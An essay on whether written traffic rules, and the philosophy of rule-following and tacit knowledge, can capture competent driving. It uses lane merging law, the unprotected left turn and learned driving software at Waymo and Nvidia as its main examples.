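# Whether written rules can capture competent driving

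## What it would mean for rules to capture good driving

Written law governs nearly every movement a driver makes on a public road. Statutes and official codes set speeds, priorities and signals, and learners study them for their licence. Drivers also rely on practised skill, on the habits of their town or country, and on a consideration for one another that no code spells out. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how much of that competence explicit rules can capture. The question is now a practical one for engineers building driverless cars (cars that perform the whole driving task with no human driver responsible at the time). They want a specification, meaning an explicit written statement of how the car must behave, precise enough to build to or check against.

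### Two lanes into one

For example, drivers on a British dual carriageway on a weekday evening might see cones closing the left-hand lane a few hundred metres ahead. Most have already moved to the right, where the queue moves at walking pace. A few have stayed on the left until the cones and now want to merge.

The written law settles part of this. Under rule 288 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain, nobody may exceed a temporary speed limit at road works or drive through the coned-off area (*Road works, level crossings and tramways (288 to 307)*). Where the works restrict the lanes, drivers are to merge in turn. Under rule 134, merging in turn is advisable only where it is safe and appropriate and the traffic is moving at very low speed (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*).

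The two rules leave most of the manoeuvre unspecified. Neither gives a figure for "very low", a length for a sufficient gap, or an order for two cars that reach the cones side by side. Neither driver can claim right of way under the Code, whose rules do not confer it "in any circumstance". Rule 288 also supports both joining the queue early and staying in the closing lane. Drivers should get into the correct lane "in good time", which sounds like a reason to join early, but merging in turn makes little sense unless somebody uses the closing lane up to the cones. Drivers should also not switch lanes to overtake queuing traffic. Someone who was in the left lane all along and passes forty stationary cars has probably broken neither instruction, though many of the drivers in the queue will think otherwise.

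Germany has made the same practice binding law. § 7(4) of its road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires drivers on the through lane to let vehicles from an ending lane move across immediately before the narrowing, one after each vehicle on the through lane. The zipper procedure, as Germans call it, fixes the place and order of merging, which the British rules leave open. However, the German Road Safety Council (DVR) reminds drivers in *Es kann so einfach sein* (2021) that the procedure does not apply on motorway slip roads, where traffic on the through carriageway has priority.

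A collision in Hamburg showed another limit of the written rules. In October 2018 a car and a lorry were side by side on a street whose two lanes narrowed into one, and a road marking showed the narrowing from both sides. The lorry driver, who had not seen the car, pulled to the right and hit it. The lorry's insurer paid half the damage. The car's owner sued for the rest and lost in three courts, the last of them Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). In *Haftungsverteilung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2022), the BGH held that the zipper rule did not directly apply, because neither lane ended and both ran into the single lane that followed. The owner argued that the vehicle on the right had priority, as one Hamburg court and some commentators had held, but the judges found no basis for this in the regulations. Neither driver had priority, even if the two arrived level and at the same speed. Only the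 general duty of mutual consideration applied, so the drivers had to agree on who went first, and if they failed, each had to let the other go.

An Austrian court would have started from Austria's own zipper rule, which the legal database JUSLINE prints as *§ 11 StVO 1960* (1960). The country's Supreme Court, the OGH (2004), extended the rule to cases where two lanes gradually narrow into one. The court required a line of traffic, but said two vehicles in each lane are enough. It also said that a driver who recklessly insists on priority under the rule may bear some of the fault, though usually the smaller share.

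### Three jobs for a specification

People want a written statement of good driving to do different jobs, and the same text can do one well and another badly. An engineer wants it to produce the behaviour, by turning what the sensors report now into an action before the car reaches a hazard. A court or an inspector wants to use it to judge the behaviour afterwards, with a record of events, witnesses and time to think. An insurer or a prosecutor wants to use it to decide who is responsible, which may be the driver, the owner, the manufacturer, or several of them in shares.

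The Hamburg ruling works well as a standard for judging drivers' conduct. The courts could use it to find that the lorry driver had not paid attention to the narrowing, that the car's driver had wrongly assumed she had priority, and that the two failings weighed about the same. But it is incomplete as an instruction for how to drive, because if the drivers fail to agree and each then lets the other go, as the BGH requires, both stand still. People resolve this by waving or creeping forward. Two cars programmed with only this rule would wait indefinitely. Their programmers would have to add a tie-break, such as priority for the right-hand lane, which the judges refused to read into the law.

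Responsibility could have differed from fault in the same case. German law attaches liability to the danger that running a vehicle creates, so a lorry can bear a larger share of the damage even if its driver drove no worse. Here the lower court did not find it proved that any extra danger from the lorry had contributed to the collision, and the even split stood. Britain goes further for officially listed self-driving vehicles. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how such a vehicle drives while it is driving itself in a valid situation. That provision is useful to an insurer, but it does not specify how the vehicle should merge.

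Conversely, a rule could produce good driving but be a poor test of it. Suppose an engineer writes a rule to merge when the gap is longer than ten metres and the car behind is closing at less than two metres a second. The rule might produce thousands of smooth merges, but a driver who breaks it by moving into a nine-metre gap at walking pace, after the driver behind nods, has done nothing wrong.

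### Rules, standards and conventions

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the required conduct in advance, from a standard, which leaves it to judgement in the situation. The speed limits in rule 124 of the Highway Code are rules. The limit for a car on a motorway is 70 mph, and a camera can detect a breach. Rule 144 contains standards, prohibiting driving "without due care and attention" or "without reasonable consideration for other road users". A driver cannot work out from those words alone how late is too late to leave a closing lane.

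The Code's distinction between "must" and "should" is separate from the distinction between rules and standards. "MUST" marks a legal requirement, and disobeying it is an offence; "should" and the plain imperative mark advice. The speed limit is a rule and the duty of due care is a standard, but both carry a "MUST". The advice also includes both rules, such as leaving a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, and standards, such as merging in turn where "safe and appropriate". A programmer who coded every "must" and skipped every "should" would therefore omit some of the Code's most precise material while keeping some of its vaguest.

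The advice has legal weight too. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to observe the Code is not in itself an offence, but any party to civil or criminal proceedings may rely on the failure to help establish or defeat liability. The judge decides how much weight to give it. In *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009), a car came over the brow of a flyover and hit three men whose own car had had an accident there. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the defence relied on two paragraphs of the Code to argue that the men shared the blame because they should have moved further down the slope to somewhere safer. The trial judge thought that the Code applied only by analogy and that it was not obvious how anyone on a flyover could have complied. The Court of Appeal let his conclusion stand.

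Standards like due care also draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. *Vulnerable road users* (39 Essex Chambers, 2021) quotes Lord Uthwatt, who in 1949 rejected the idea that drivers may assume everyone else will take reasonable care. He held that a driver need not foresee every folly, but may not ignore "the teachings of experience as to the form those follies commonly take". The court expects drivers to know these common follies, though the judgment does not list them.

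An unwritten convention is a regular way of acting that road users expect of one another although no law states it. At the cones, a driver in the queue who flashes the headlights usually means "come in". Under rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code, drivers should flash only to show that they are there, and should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. The Code would have little reason to include that warning unless drivers often used the flash as an invitation. Many British drivers who are let in say thank you by blinking their hazard lights, although rule 116 lets a moving driver use them only to warn of a hazard ahead on a motorway or unrestricted dual carriageway. Someone who knew only the Code would miss both messages. Trusting the flash completely is also a mistake, because rule 111 would count against the driver after a collision.

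Under § 11(3) of Germany's road traffic regulations, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a driver with priority must give it up when the traffic situation requires. Others may rely on this only if they have reached an understanding with that driver. The provision gives legal effect to this understanding but does not specify how people must reach it.

### What remains when the gaps are filled

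Suppose someone filled the gaps in the rules by putting a number on "very low speed", specifying who goes first at the cones, and listing what each headlight signal means. Several arguments from twentieth-century philosophy imply that the rules would still not determine how to apply them.

Gilbert Ryle gave the best known of these arguments in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the belief that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule or maxim and then acting on it. On this view, a driver who merges well has first consulted the rule about merging in turn. But people can consult rules well or badly. A driver may recall the wrong rule, recall the right one too late, or apply it at 60 mph, where rule 134 does not recommend it. To consult well, the driver would first have to consult a rule about which rules to consult, and another before that, without end, so nobody could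 ever start. Ryle concluded that some intelligent performance involves no prior consultation. He called the knowledge behind it knowing how, as distinct from knowing that something is so.

Allen (2019), in *The Tacit Dimensions of Normative Rules*, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Allen grants that one can write a sub-rule for when it is right to overtake on the wrong side of the road, but the driver still has to judge whether it applies. He argues that no list of such sub-rules could ever be complete, because each would need further rules for its own application and no list provides for new situations.

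Novelty is a more serious objection to a specification than the regress is. The regress rules out consulting rules as the source of all intelligent action, but a written rule can still describe a skill correctly when the skilled person never consults it. Polanyi himself worked out that cyclists stay upright by turning the handlebars towards the side on which they are falling. Allen notes that no cyclist can apply that rule explicitly, yet cyclists act in accordance with it. A builder could make a machine that steers the same way. Novelty matters more because a description drawn from past merges may be wrong about the next one, though a person's habits come from past merges as well.

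Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in sections 185 to 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) concerns what a rule means. A pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 1004, 1008, 1012 after 1000, and insists that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit his understanding of "add two" as well as they fit the teacher's. If the teacher explains the rule in other words, the pupil can take those in an unexpected way too. The driving rule "merge in turn" similarly leaves open whether a lorry with a trailer counts as one vehicle. A learner could count by length and let three cars in for one lorry, and every merge of ordinary cars he had watched would fit his understanding of the rule.

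Wittgenstein traced the paradox that any action can be made to fit any rule to the mistaken assumption that we must always interpret a rule before we follow it. He thought we can also grasp a rule in a way that shows in what we call following it or going against it in actual cases. This depends on custom. A signpost, for example, guides a traveller only where people regularly use signposts. Readers dispute what follows from this. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), found a deep scepticism that only the agreement of a community could remedy. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker answered in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that Wittgenstein had described the paradox in order to dismiss it. On either reading, the words of rule 134 do not by themselves settle what counts as a turn.

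H. L. A. Hart made a related point about statutes in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The word "vehicle" plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words cover some cases clearly and leave others undecided. He traced it to two limits on lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they would want in unforeseen cases, such as whether peace in the park should give way to children with motorised toys. Rules of interpretation cannot remove the uncertainty, because they consist of general words too. Courts have to settle such questions as cases arise. In the Austrian zipper cases, the OGH decided that two vehicles in each lane make a line of traffic, and a later court may have to decide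 how far apart the two can be. Programmers who translate traffic law into logic encounter the same undefined terms.

Hart believed that a rule's words at least settled the clear cases. Lon Fuller disputed even that in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to an earlier lecture of Hart's. He described local patriots who want to mount a Second World War military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but few people would think that the ban was aimed at it. If Fuller is right, matching words to objects sometimes fails in clear cases as well as borderline ones, and whoever applies the rule needs some idea of what it is for.

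### People and machines alike

These arguments are about rules in general and contain no premise about computers, so they do not prove that a machine could never drive well. People apply rules every day too. The drivers at the cones merge without an endless supply of further rules, so at some point they must rely on something other than a rule. Ryle thought this was a trained ability, and Wittgenstein thought it was a shared custom. For Hart, in undecided cases, it was a choice by the judge or official.

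Ryle's regress also stops in a computer, because the processor's circuits carry out its instructions without needing further instructions on how to do so. A learned driving policy is software that chooses how the car moves. It is trained on data or simulation instead of being written rule by rule, so it may contain no sentence about merging. The regress therefore does not show that driverless cars are impossible, because the same reasoning would imply that humans cannot drive.

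This result removes an argument against the machine but supplies none in its favour. Wittgenstein remarked, in sections 193 and 194, that we talk of a machine as if all its future movements were already in it, and forget that parts can bend or break. Studying the circuits can help explain what a machine does, but it doesn't establish what the machine should have done. A follower of Wittgenstein could also object that a car which merges correctly only conforms to the rule, whereas a person who has grown up with the custom follows it. Conforming may be enough to produce the behaviour, but the objection is stronger when it comes to responsibility, since we blame drivers partly because they understood what the others at the cones expected of them.

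Ryle's own conclusion is also disputed. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They first rejected Ryle's regress argument, which needs two premises: that whenever people do something they use their knowledge of how to do it, and that whenever they use knowledge of a fact they first contemplate that fact. The first premise holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. The second is false if contemplating is intentional. Borrowing a point from Carl Ginet, they observed that a man who turns a doorknob shows his knowledge that turning it opens the door without pausing to think so. If contemplating instead just happens, it requires no know-how, so the regress does not start.

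In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued from grammar that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. "She knows how to merge" is built like "she knows where to merge" or "she knows when to merge", and to know where to merge is to know, of some place, that it is the place to do it. So to know how to merge is to know, of some way of merging, that it is a way for her to merge. This also explains how someone can know how to do a thing without being able to do it. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt she can no longer perform, and an elderly driving instructor may know how to steer through a line of cones but no longer be able to. Ian Rumfitt objected in *Savoir Faire* (2003) that the grammar is less uniform than it looks, since French speakers say that someone "knows to swim", with no question word.

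Stanley and Williamson themselves added a qualification that is important for anyone who wants to write a specification. A person can watch a cyclist and know that *that* is a way for her to ride, yet still not know how to ride. To know how, she must grasp the same fact under what they called a practical mode of presentation, a way of thinking of it that has to do with carrying it out. John Koethe objected in a 2002 reply that this brings back Ryle's know-how under another name. Even if his objection fails, a fact that someone can know only in this way can't be learned from a page. A driving instructor can truthfully tell a learner "now, like that", but the same words printed in a manual wouldn't help her at the next set of cones.

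## The left turn across oncoming traffic and the claim that driving cannot be programmed

Where people drive on the right, a left turn at a junction cuts across the oncoming lanes. If the traffic light has no arrow for turning cars, engineers call the turn unprotected. The driver has to pick a gap in the oncoming traffic while watching for people crossing the side street. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this turn as an example of work that computers could not easily take over from people. Within a few years, technology writers were citing their example as a failed forecast.

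### What Levy and Murnane claimed

The economists Levy and Murnane were correcting an earlier exaggeration. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Like many computer scientists of the time, its members expected computers to process information in every way people do. Levy and Murnane replied that computers had mastered only some of those ways. A computer could already play good chess in 1964, but forty years later nobody had programmed one to cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl, which a four-year-old can do.

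Their second chapter, "Why People Still Matter", arranges tasks along a spectrum. Arithmetic is at one end, because people know its rules and can write them down. Mortgage lending is close to that end, since a credit score predicts repayment well enough for most decisions to follow a rule. They put driving at the other end, among pattern-recognition tasks whose rules nobody can state. One passage, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2011) quote in *Race Against the Machine*, describes an imagined attempt to program a truck driver's behaviour. A programmer could begin with a video camera and other sensors, but these capture only what the driver sees, hears and feels.

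An extract in John Naughton's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes the left turn. The driver faces oncoming cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman. The hard part is estimating where each one is and how likely it is to be a hazard. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a study of which jobs computers might take over, quotes Levy and Murnane's remark that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a ...".

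They were more cautious than their reputation suggests. They called the programming enormously difficult "at present", made an exception for highly structured situations, and said that computers could not "easily" substitute for drivers. They also wrote in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. However, they assumed that somebody would have to discover a set of rules for the turn before a machine could make it.

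### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea behind this assumption came from Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it. He also wrote that thorough schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor, Levy and Murnane quoted him in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), which divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, which included driving through city traffic.

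The economists based their forecast of what machines would do on Polanyi's observation about what people can say, but the forecast also depends on two other premises. The first is that if drivers cannot state the rules of their skill, nobody else can find them. Polanyi's own rule for balancing a bicycle counts against this, since no cyclist could have reported it. The second, which engineers later abandoned, is that a machine can acquire a skill only from somebody who states its rules.

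Autor named the difficulty in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and saw two ways around it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less tacit knowledge, as factories do. Autor thought Google's experimental car relied heavily on this method, because it needed detailed maps that people had prepared beforehand. In a 2015 article he compared it to a train on invisible tracks. The other way is machine learning, in which programmers supply examples and software fits a procedure to them. He had doubts about how far this would go, because a chair is defined by people being able to sit on it, and photographs show only what it looks like.

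*Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, a paper from MIT's economics department, presents Autor as a stronger sceptic who holds that machines will never fully replace the human capacity to generate and maintain tacit knowledge. This goes beyond the claim that some existing skills are hard to describe. Even if engineers copied everything drivers know today, drivers would keep developing new habits that someone would have to copy.

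### Two accounts of what a driver learns

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, argued that the way people acquire skills implies a limit on what machines can do. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill acquisition and used a learner driver as one of their examples.

A novice follows rules based on things that anyone can identify without experience, such as a rule to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens for an engine that is racing or straining. No instructor can define that sound in words, so the learner has to hear examples of it. By the third stage, competence, the driver notices more cues than she can attend to, so she copes by choosing a plan. Leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, she considers her speed, the road surface and how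 much of a hurry she is in, then decides whether she is going too fast and what to do about it. If she starts to skid, she is shaken because she chose the plan. A proficient driver on a wet bend feels immediately that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert has the same feeling and lifts her foot without deciding to.

On this account, rules are useful mainly at the start. The brothers concluded that a program built from experts' rules could reach competence at best. They argued that when a programmer presses an expert for rules, the expert falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses. Their evidence was mostly careful description of how skilled action feels to drivers, pilots and chess players. It doesn't rule out that the brain follows rules nobody is aware of, as critics have noted. But it explains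 why interviewing good drivers is a poor way to write a driving program.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff, divided up tacit knowledge differently in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One of his categories, somatic tacit knowledge, depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Cyclists cannot use Polanyi's rule for balancing because they would have to calculate too quickly. On the Moon, where a bicycle would fall over more slowly, a rider might follow it as an instruction. A machine with fast enough processors can follow it on Earth, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

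Riding a bicycle in traffic requires a different kind of knowledge. The cyclist needs to know when to catch a driver's eye, when to avoid it, and which gaps drivers will concede. This knowledge varies between countries and changes over time. Collins called it collective tacit knowledge. He thought it belonged to the society rather than to any one person, and that individuals could acquire it only by living among the people who share it. He saw no way to build a machine that had it.

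The two accounts imply different limits. For the Dreyfuses the obstacle is the method of writing rules, so a car that runs on them should drive like their competent driver, whether on an empty wet bend or at a crowded junction. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) allows that a machine that learns from examples, such as a neural network, might escape this limit. But it would have to generalise as people do, treating as similar the situations that people find similar, and that might require a human-like body and needs.

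For Collins, the obstacle is the content of the knowledge. On his account, machines should be able to handle the wet bend by whatever method, including written rules, but should have trouble where the right move depends on what local people expect of one another. Changing the method would not help there unless it made the machine a participant in the society. The left turn involves both kinds of problem, because timing the gap is mostly mechanics but working out whether an oncoming driver has slowed down to let you go is social.

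### From the desert to the city

Driverless vehicles surpassed the 2004 forecast in several steps, which didn't all depend on the same method. In March of that year DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave desert, and the best entrant covered a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, though neither race involved turning across oncoming traffic. According to slides from the European research project Technequality, the 2005 winner succeeded because of machine learning rather than hand-coded rules.

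DARPA's Urban Challenge of 2007 required vehicles to handle junctions and moving cars on the streets of a closed air force base. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Boss, turned across traffic using a rule its programmers had written. It added up the time the manoeuvre would take, an allowance for delays in its own system and a minimum spacing, and went if the approaching car would take longer than that to arrive. So three years after Levy and Murnane's book, a written rule for the left turn worked. But the organisers had left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, which made the course something like the highly structured situation for which the two economists had made an exception.

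Google announced in October 2010 that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. According to the *New Yorker* article that Naughton quotes, the team took about a year and a half to complete ten hundred-mile routes around San Francisco Bay, and a trip did not count if the human driver touched the wheel or brakes even once. Naughton, who had believed that computers could not drive, took this as a refutation. But according to the same article, the cars had always had a human ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that a car left to itself could go about fifty thousand miles on freeways before making a major mistake, which he considered too risky.

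Economists revised their views too. Daniel Susskind used the 2003 paper's treatment of driving as an example of how his field had often underestimated machines. Levy himself (2018), in *Computers and populism*, listed autonomous long-distance trucks among the technologies whose near-term effects on jobs he wanted to project. By early 2021 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running cars with nobody at the wheel within about fifty square miles of suburban Arizona. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, point out that a large staff supported them. Waymo's taxis now make unprotected left turns daily in several large American cities.

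### One turn, step by step

Suppose one of these taxis has pulled forward on a green light and is waiting to turn left across two oncoming lanes. A car is approaching in the nearer lane, and a pedestrian stands at the corner of the side street. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) outlines the software that handles such situations.

The taxi's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply readings that a neural network combines over time into a description of the scene, including objects and their positions and speeds. The network also passes on long lists of numbers that encode details no label covers. It learned from examples to separate people from the shopfronts and billboards behind them, without Waymo's engineers writing a definition of a pedestrian. A slower network, built with Google's Gemini model, adds broader knowledge about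 unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle, which a car should keep away from even if the lane beside it is clear.

The next step is prediction, and part of it is school physics. If the oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where the paths cross and travelling at 15 metres a second, it will arrive in 4 seconds. If the taxi has to travel 16 metres to clear the lane and accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, it also needs 4 seconds, so it should wait. At 90 metres, the oncoming car would take 6 seconds, and the taxi would be clear with 2 seconds to spare. A programmer could write all of that down, as Boss's programmers did.

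The arithmetic assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If it starts to brake, its driver may be about to turn, may have seen the pedestrian, or may be offering to let the taxi go. Waymo's *MotionLM* (2023) addresses this kind of problem by predicting movement much as a language model predicts words. The model splits each road user's path into short steps and predicts the next step from the steps everyone has taken so far, so the forecast for the braking car can depend on what the taxi does. The model outputs a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

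For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models of this sort on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that prediction errors fell along a regular curve as they used more computation for training. The improvement came from larger networks and more recorded driving rather than from the discovery of rules, which is how Levy and Murnane had imagined progress.

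The software also has to generate candidate paths for the taxi itself, such as turning now, creeping forward or staying put. Each path is a series of positions over the next few seconds. In Waymo's design, the part of the system that predicts what other road users will do also produces these paths. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from Nvidia, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, describes a variation in which the model first writes a short explanation, for instance that it will yield because someone is on the crossing, and then produces a path. Nvidia reported that this model's planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than that of a version that produced only the path.

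A learned driving policy then favours one candidate over the others, based on a calculation over millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. Some of the training is imitation, in which the developers reward the network for matching what human drivers did. A network trained only by imitation is weak in situations that the humans rarely got into. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo therefore combined imitation with trial and error in simulation, using simple rewards for staying safe, and their policy had fewer failures in the hardest scenes. For similar reasons Wayve, a London company whose cars learn to drive largely from camera video, built *GAIA-2* (2025), a generator of artificial scenes. Wayve's engineers can specify the weather, the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and get matching video from several cameras.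 They could use it to rehearse a left turn during which an oncoming car runs the red light.

Before the taxi moves, a separate layer of software checks the chosen path. Waymo describes this layer as rigorous but doesn't list its tests. A hand-written check would probably reject any path that crosses a stop line on red, or on which the taxi's outline overlaps the predicted outline of another road user. Nvidia went further in the system it presented in January 2026 for a Mercedes-Benz saloon whose human driver stays responsible. A conventional driving program runs beside the learned one, and an evaluator switches control to the conventional program when its confidence in the learned one is too low. These checks still depend on learned perception, so a rule against driving into pedestrians can't be applied to a pedestrian the network misses.

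The cycle repeats many times a second; Nvidia's model takes about a tenth of a second for each pass. So the taxi can change its decision after it starts to turn. If it creeps forward and the braking car speeds up again, the taxi can stop, as long as it hasn't yet entered that car's lane.

### Which claim failed

Levy and Murnane wrote about discovering rules that replicate a driver's behaviour, and nobody has published such a set. If they also meant that computers would not make the turn, they were wrong. Stilgoe recounts in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that developers began by programming the cars with "if-then-else" instructions, then turned to learning from data as they realised how many situations the instructions would have to cover. That is roughly what Levy and Murnane would have predicted. Boss made the turn on a simplified course using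 a rule for gaps, which shows that a machine does not have to replicate human driving in full, at least when the surroundings are simple enough.

Written rules also remain, both in the final checks and in the rewards that developers choose for training. Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed more than fifty people between 2019 and 2021, including developers and academic researchers, and report that all of them admitted a car could not learn entirely by itself from data and had to be taught some rules. These might include traffic law and typical driving habits, some of which break the law. The networks have improved greatly since then, but the companies' own accounts from 2025 and 2026 still describe systems that combine learning with explicit checks.

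One can object that a trained network is itself a set of rules. Its weights and the arithmetic that combines them form a procedure as definite as any other computer program, and one could print it out. Given the same inputs, and the same random numbers if it uses any, it produces the same output. On this view, training did discover the rules for the left turn, and Levy and Murnane failed only to imagine that a computer would discover them. Stilgoe notes that engineers call the process "rule learning" or "rule extraction", and he quotes Thrun as saying that "the data can make better rules". But he also quotes Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman, two writers on driverless cars, who see the advantage of deep learning as being "not rule bound".

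The objection is right about formal procedures. The taxi is a counterexample to the claim that no formal procedure can make the turn, and so to any version of the Dreyfuses' argument that covers every program a computer could run. But the Dreyfuses meant only rules about features that people can recognise and name, such as a speed or the sound of an engine, and the weights contain no such rules in readable form.

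The narrower sense matters most to someone who wants a specification. An engineer could reproduce the behaviour from the printout by running it on another computer, but the printout would be almost useless to an inspector who wanted to know whether the taxi should have gone. If the network had learned to turn too early, the weights would record that just as accurately. Stilgoe makes a related complaint that learned systems gain the ability to deal with unfamiliar information but lose the ability to account for their actions. Nvidia's written explanations partly address this. By the company's own measure, further training made them agree with the chosen path 37% more often, which also means that a fluent explanation can fail to match the path.

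The engineering record so far supports only the modest claim that nobody has written down, in terms people can read and check, what a good driver does at a busy junction. The most capable machines reached their current ability without such a description. This doesn't prove that one is impossible, and researchers may yet extract readable rules from trained networks.

### Does training amount to joining a society?

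The driverless taxi is harder to fit into Collins's account. It manages gaps and bends, as he would expect, but it also handles much of the negotiation between drivers, which he had thought only members of a society could do. One explanation is that half a million hours of recorded driving contain much of the collective knowledge he described. The recordings include drivers conceding gaps, and a network can learn the convention from these examples without anybody stating it.

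Collins did not accept that absorbing such records makes a machine a member of society. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), which is mainly about language, he argued that no computer would have full human-like intelligence unless it was fully embedded in ordinary human society, and that incremental progress with existing techniques would not achieve this. A network trained on past conduct has a copy of what a society did up to a certain date, whereas members keep up with the society's changes and help to bring them about.

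A defender of driverless taxis could answer that they do take part, since they share the road every day, other drivers react to them, and their developers retrain them on the results. But an engineer told Tennant and Stilgoe that "No vehicle learns". He explained that the car only performs and records, and the learning happens later on the company's computers. His account favours Collins, because a person who gets honked at in a new city changes their own driving by the next day.

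In Pittsburgh the difference could affect the left turn itself. By local custom, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, and the first oncoming driver holds back to allow it, although Pennsylvania law gives the oncoming driver priority. A network trained on enough Pittsburgh driving could learn to predict this "Pittsburgh left", and even to perform it. A network trained in Phoenix, where drivers seldom do this, would have little evidence for predicting that an oncoming car would turn across its path when the light changed. Collins would say that only the Pittsburgh network has the local knowledge, and that its knowledge is second-hand. How the network acquired that knowledge may not matter for the safety of the turn, provided its developers notice when the custom changes. They would also have to decide whether a taxi should follow a custom that breaks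 the law, and they could not settle that from recorded driving, however much they had.

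## Who goes first when the written rule does not settle it

The Pittsburgh left is a custom that overrides a clear law, but at other junctions several clear laws apply at once and don't settle who goes first. Körkortonline's *Priority rules*, a lesson from a Swedish driving-theory site, describes you and two other drivers meeting at a junction. You are going straight on, so driver A, who is turning across your path, must give way to you. Driver B must give way to A, who is coming from B's right, and you must give way to B, who is coming from your right. Each driver must therefore give way to another, and a further rule forbids anyone to enter the junction if they risk having to stop in the middle of it.

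Drivers work out who goes first every day when the written rule does not settle it, mostly without speaking. Researchers have studied how they do this by questioning drivers, filming junctions, and observing encounters between human drivers and driverless cars.

### What drivers do at junctions

Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield to another driver in ten hypothetical crossings. None of the crossings had a major road, so the formal rule was always to give way to traffic from the right. The drivers' answers depended on the other car's direction, but also on the other driver's behaviour and the width of the roads. Some drivers said they rarely yielded, and others said they always did. A third group mostly followed the right-hand rule, and the rest varied from crossing to crossing.

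A driver who rarely yields and one who always does will pass each other smoothly, whichever of them came from the right. Two who rarely yield may collide, and two who always yield will both wait. So it helps to know how readily the other driver yields, which the right-hand rule doesn't cover. These were answers about imaginary junctions, though, and people may be less patient when they are actually driving.

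*Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* reports preliminary results from observing 25 crossings in Swedish cities for six hours each. Even where signs and markings required drivers to yield to cyclists, 30% did not, and fewer yielded where cars were going faster.

Some unwritten behaviour is regular. In *An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections*, Smith, Thome and colleagues calculated how much distance remained between vehicles when a driver turned across another's path. At any one junction the distances were virtually the same across scenarios, though the researchers had expected them to vary widely. The distances did differ between junctions, and the researchers suggested that drivers have tacit knowledge of the margin that suits each place. An engineer could write that margin down, but would have to measure it separately at each junction.

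Nissan hired social scientists to collect this kind of knowledge for its driverless cars. It wanted a car that would neither drive too aggressively nor yield constantly. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016) describe how their team in Silicon Valley filmed city junctions, interviewed people on the spot, and travelled with drivers and pedestrians, then reviewed the recordings with them. The team also gathered material in São Paulo and Amsterdam.

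At an American four-way stop, every car must stop, and cars then leave in the order they arrived, with priority for the car on the right if there is a conflict. But cars stop at different distances from their lines and some never fully stop, so it is often unclear who arrived first. Drivers also break the order in ways that others accept. For example, a driver may cross out of turn by following a car that has priority, which Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin call piggybacking. Their team counted its work on piggybacking among its successes because it could describe the practice well enough to contribute to the autonomous car's software.

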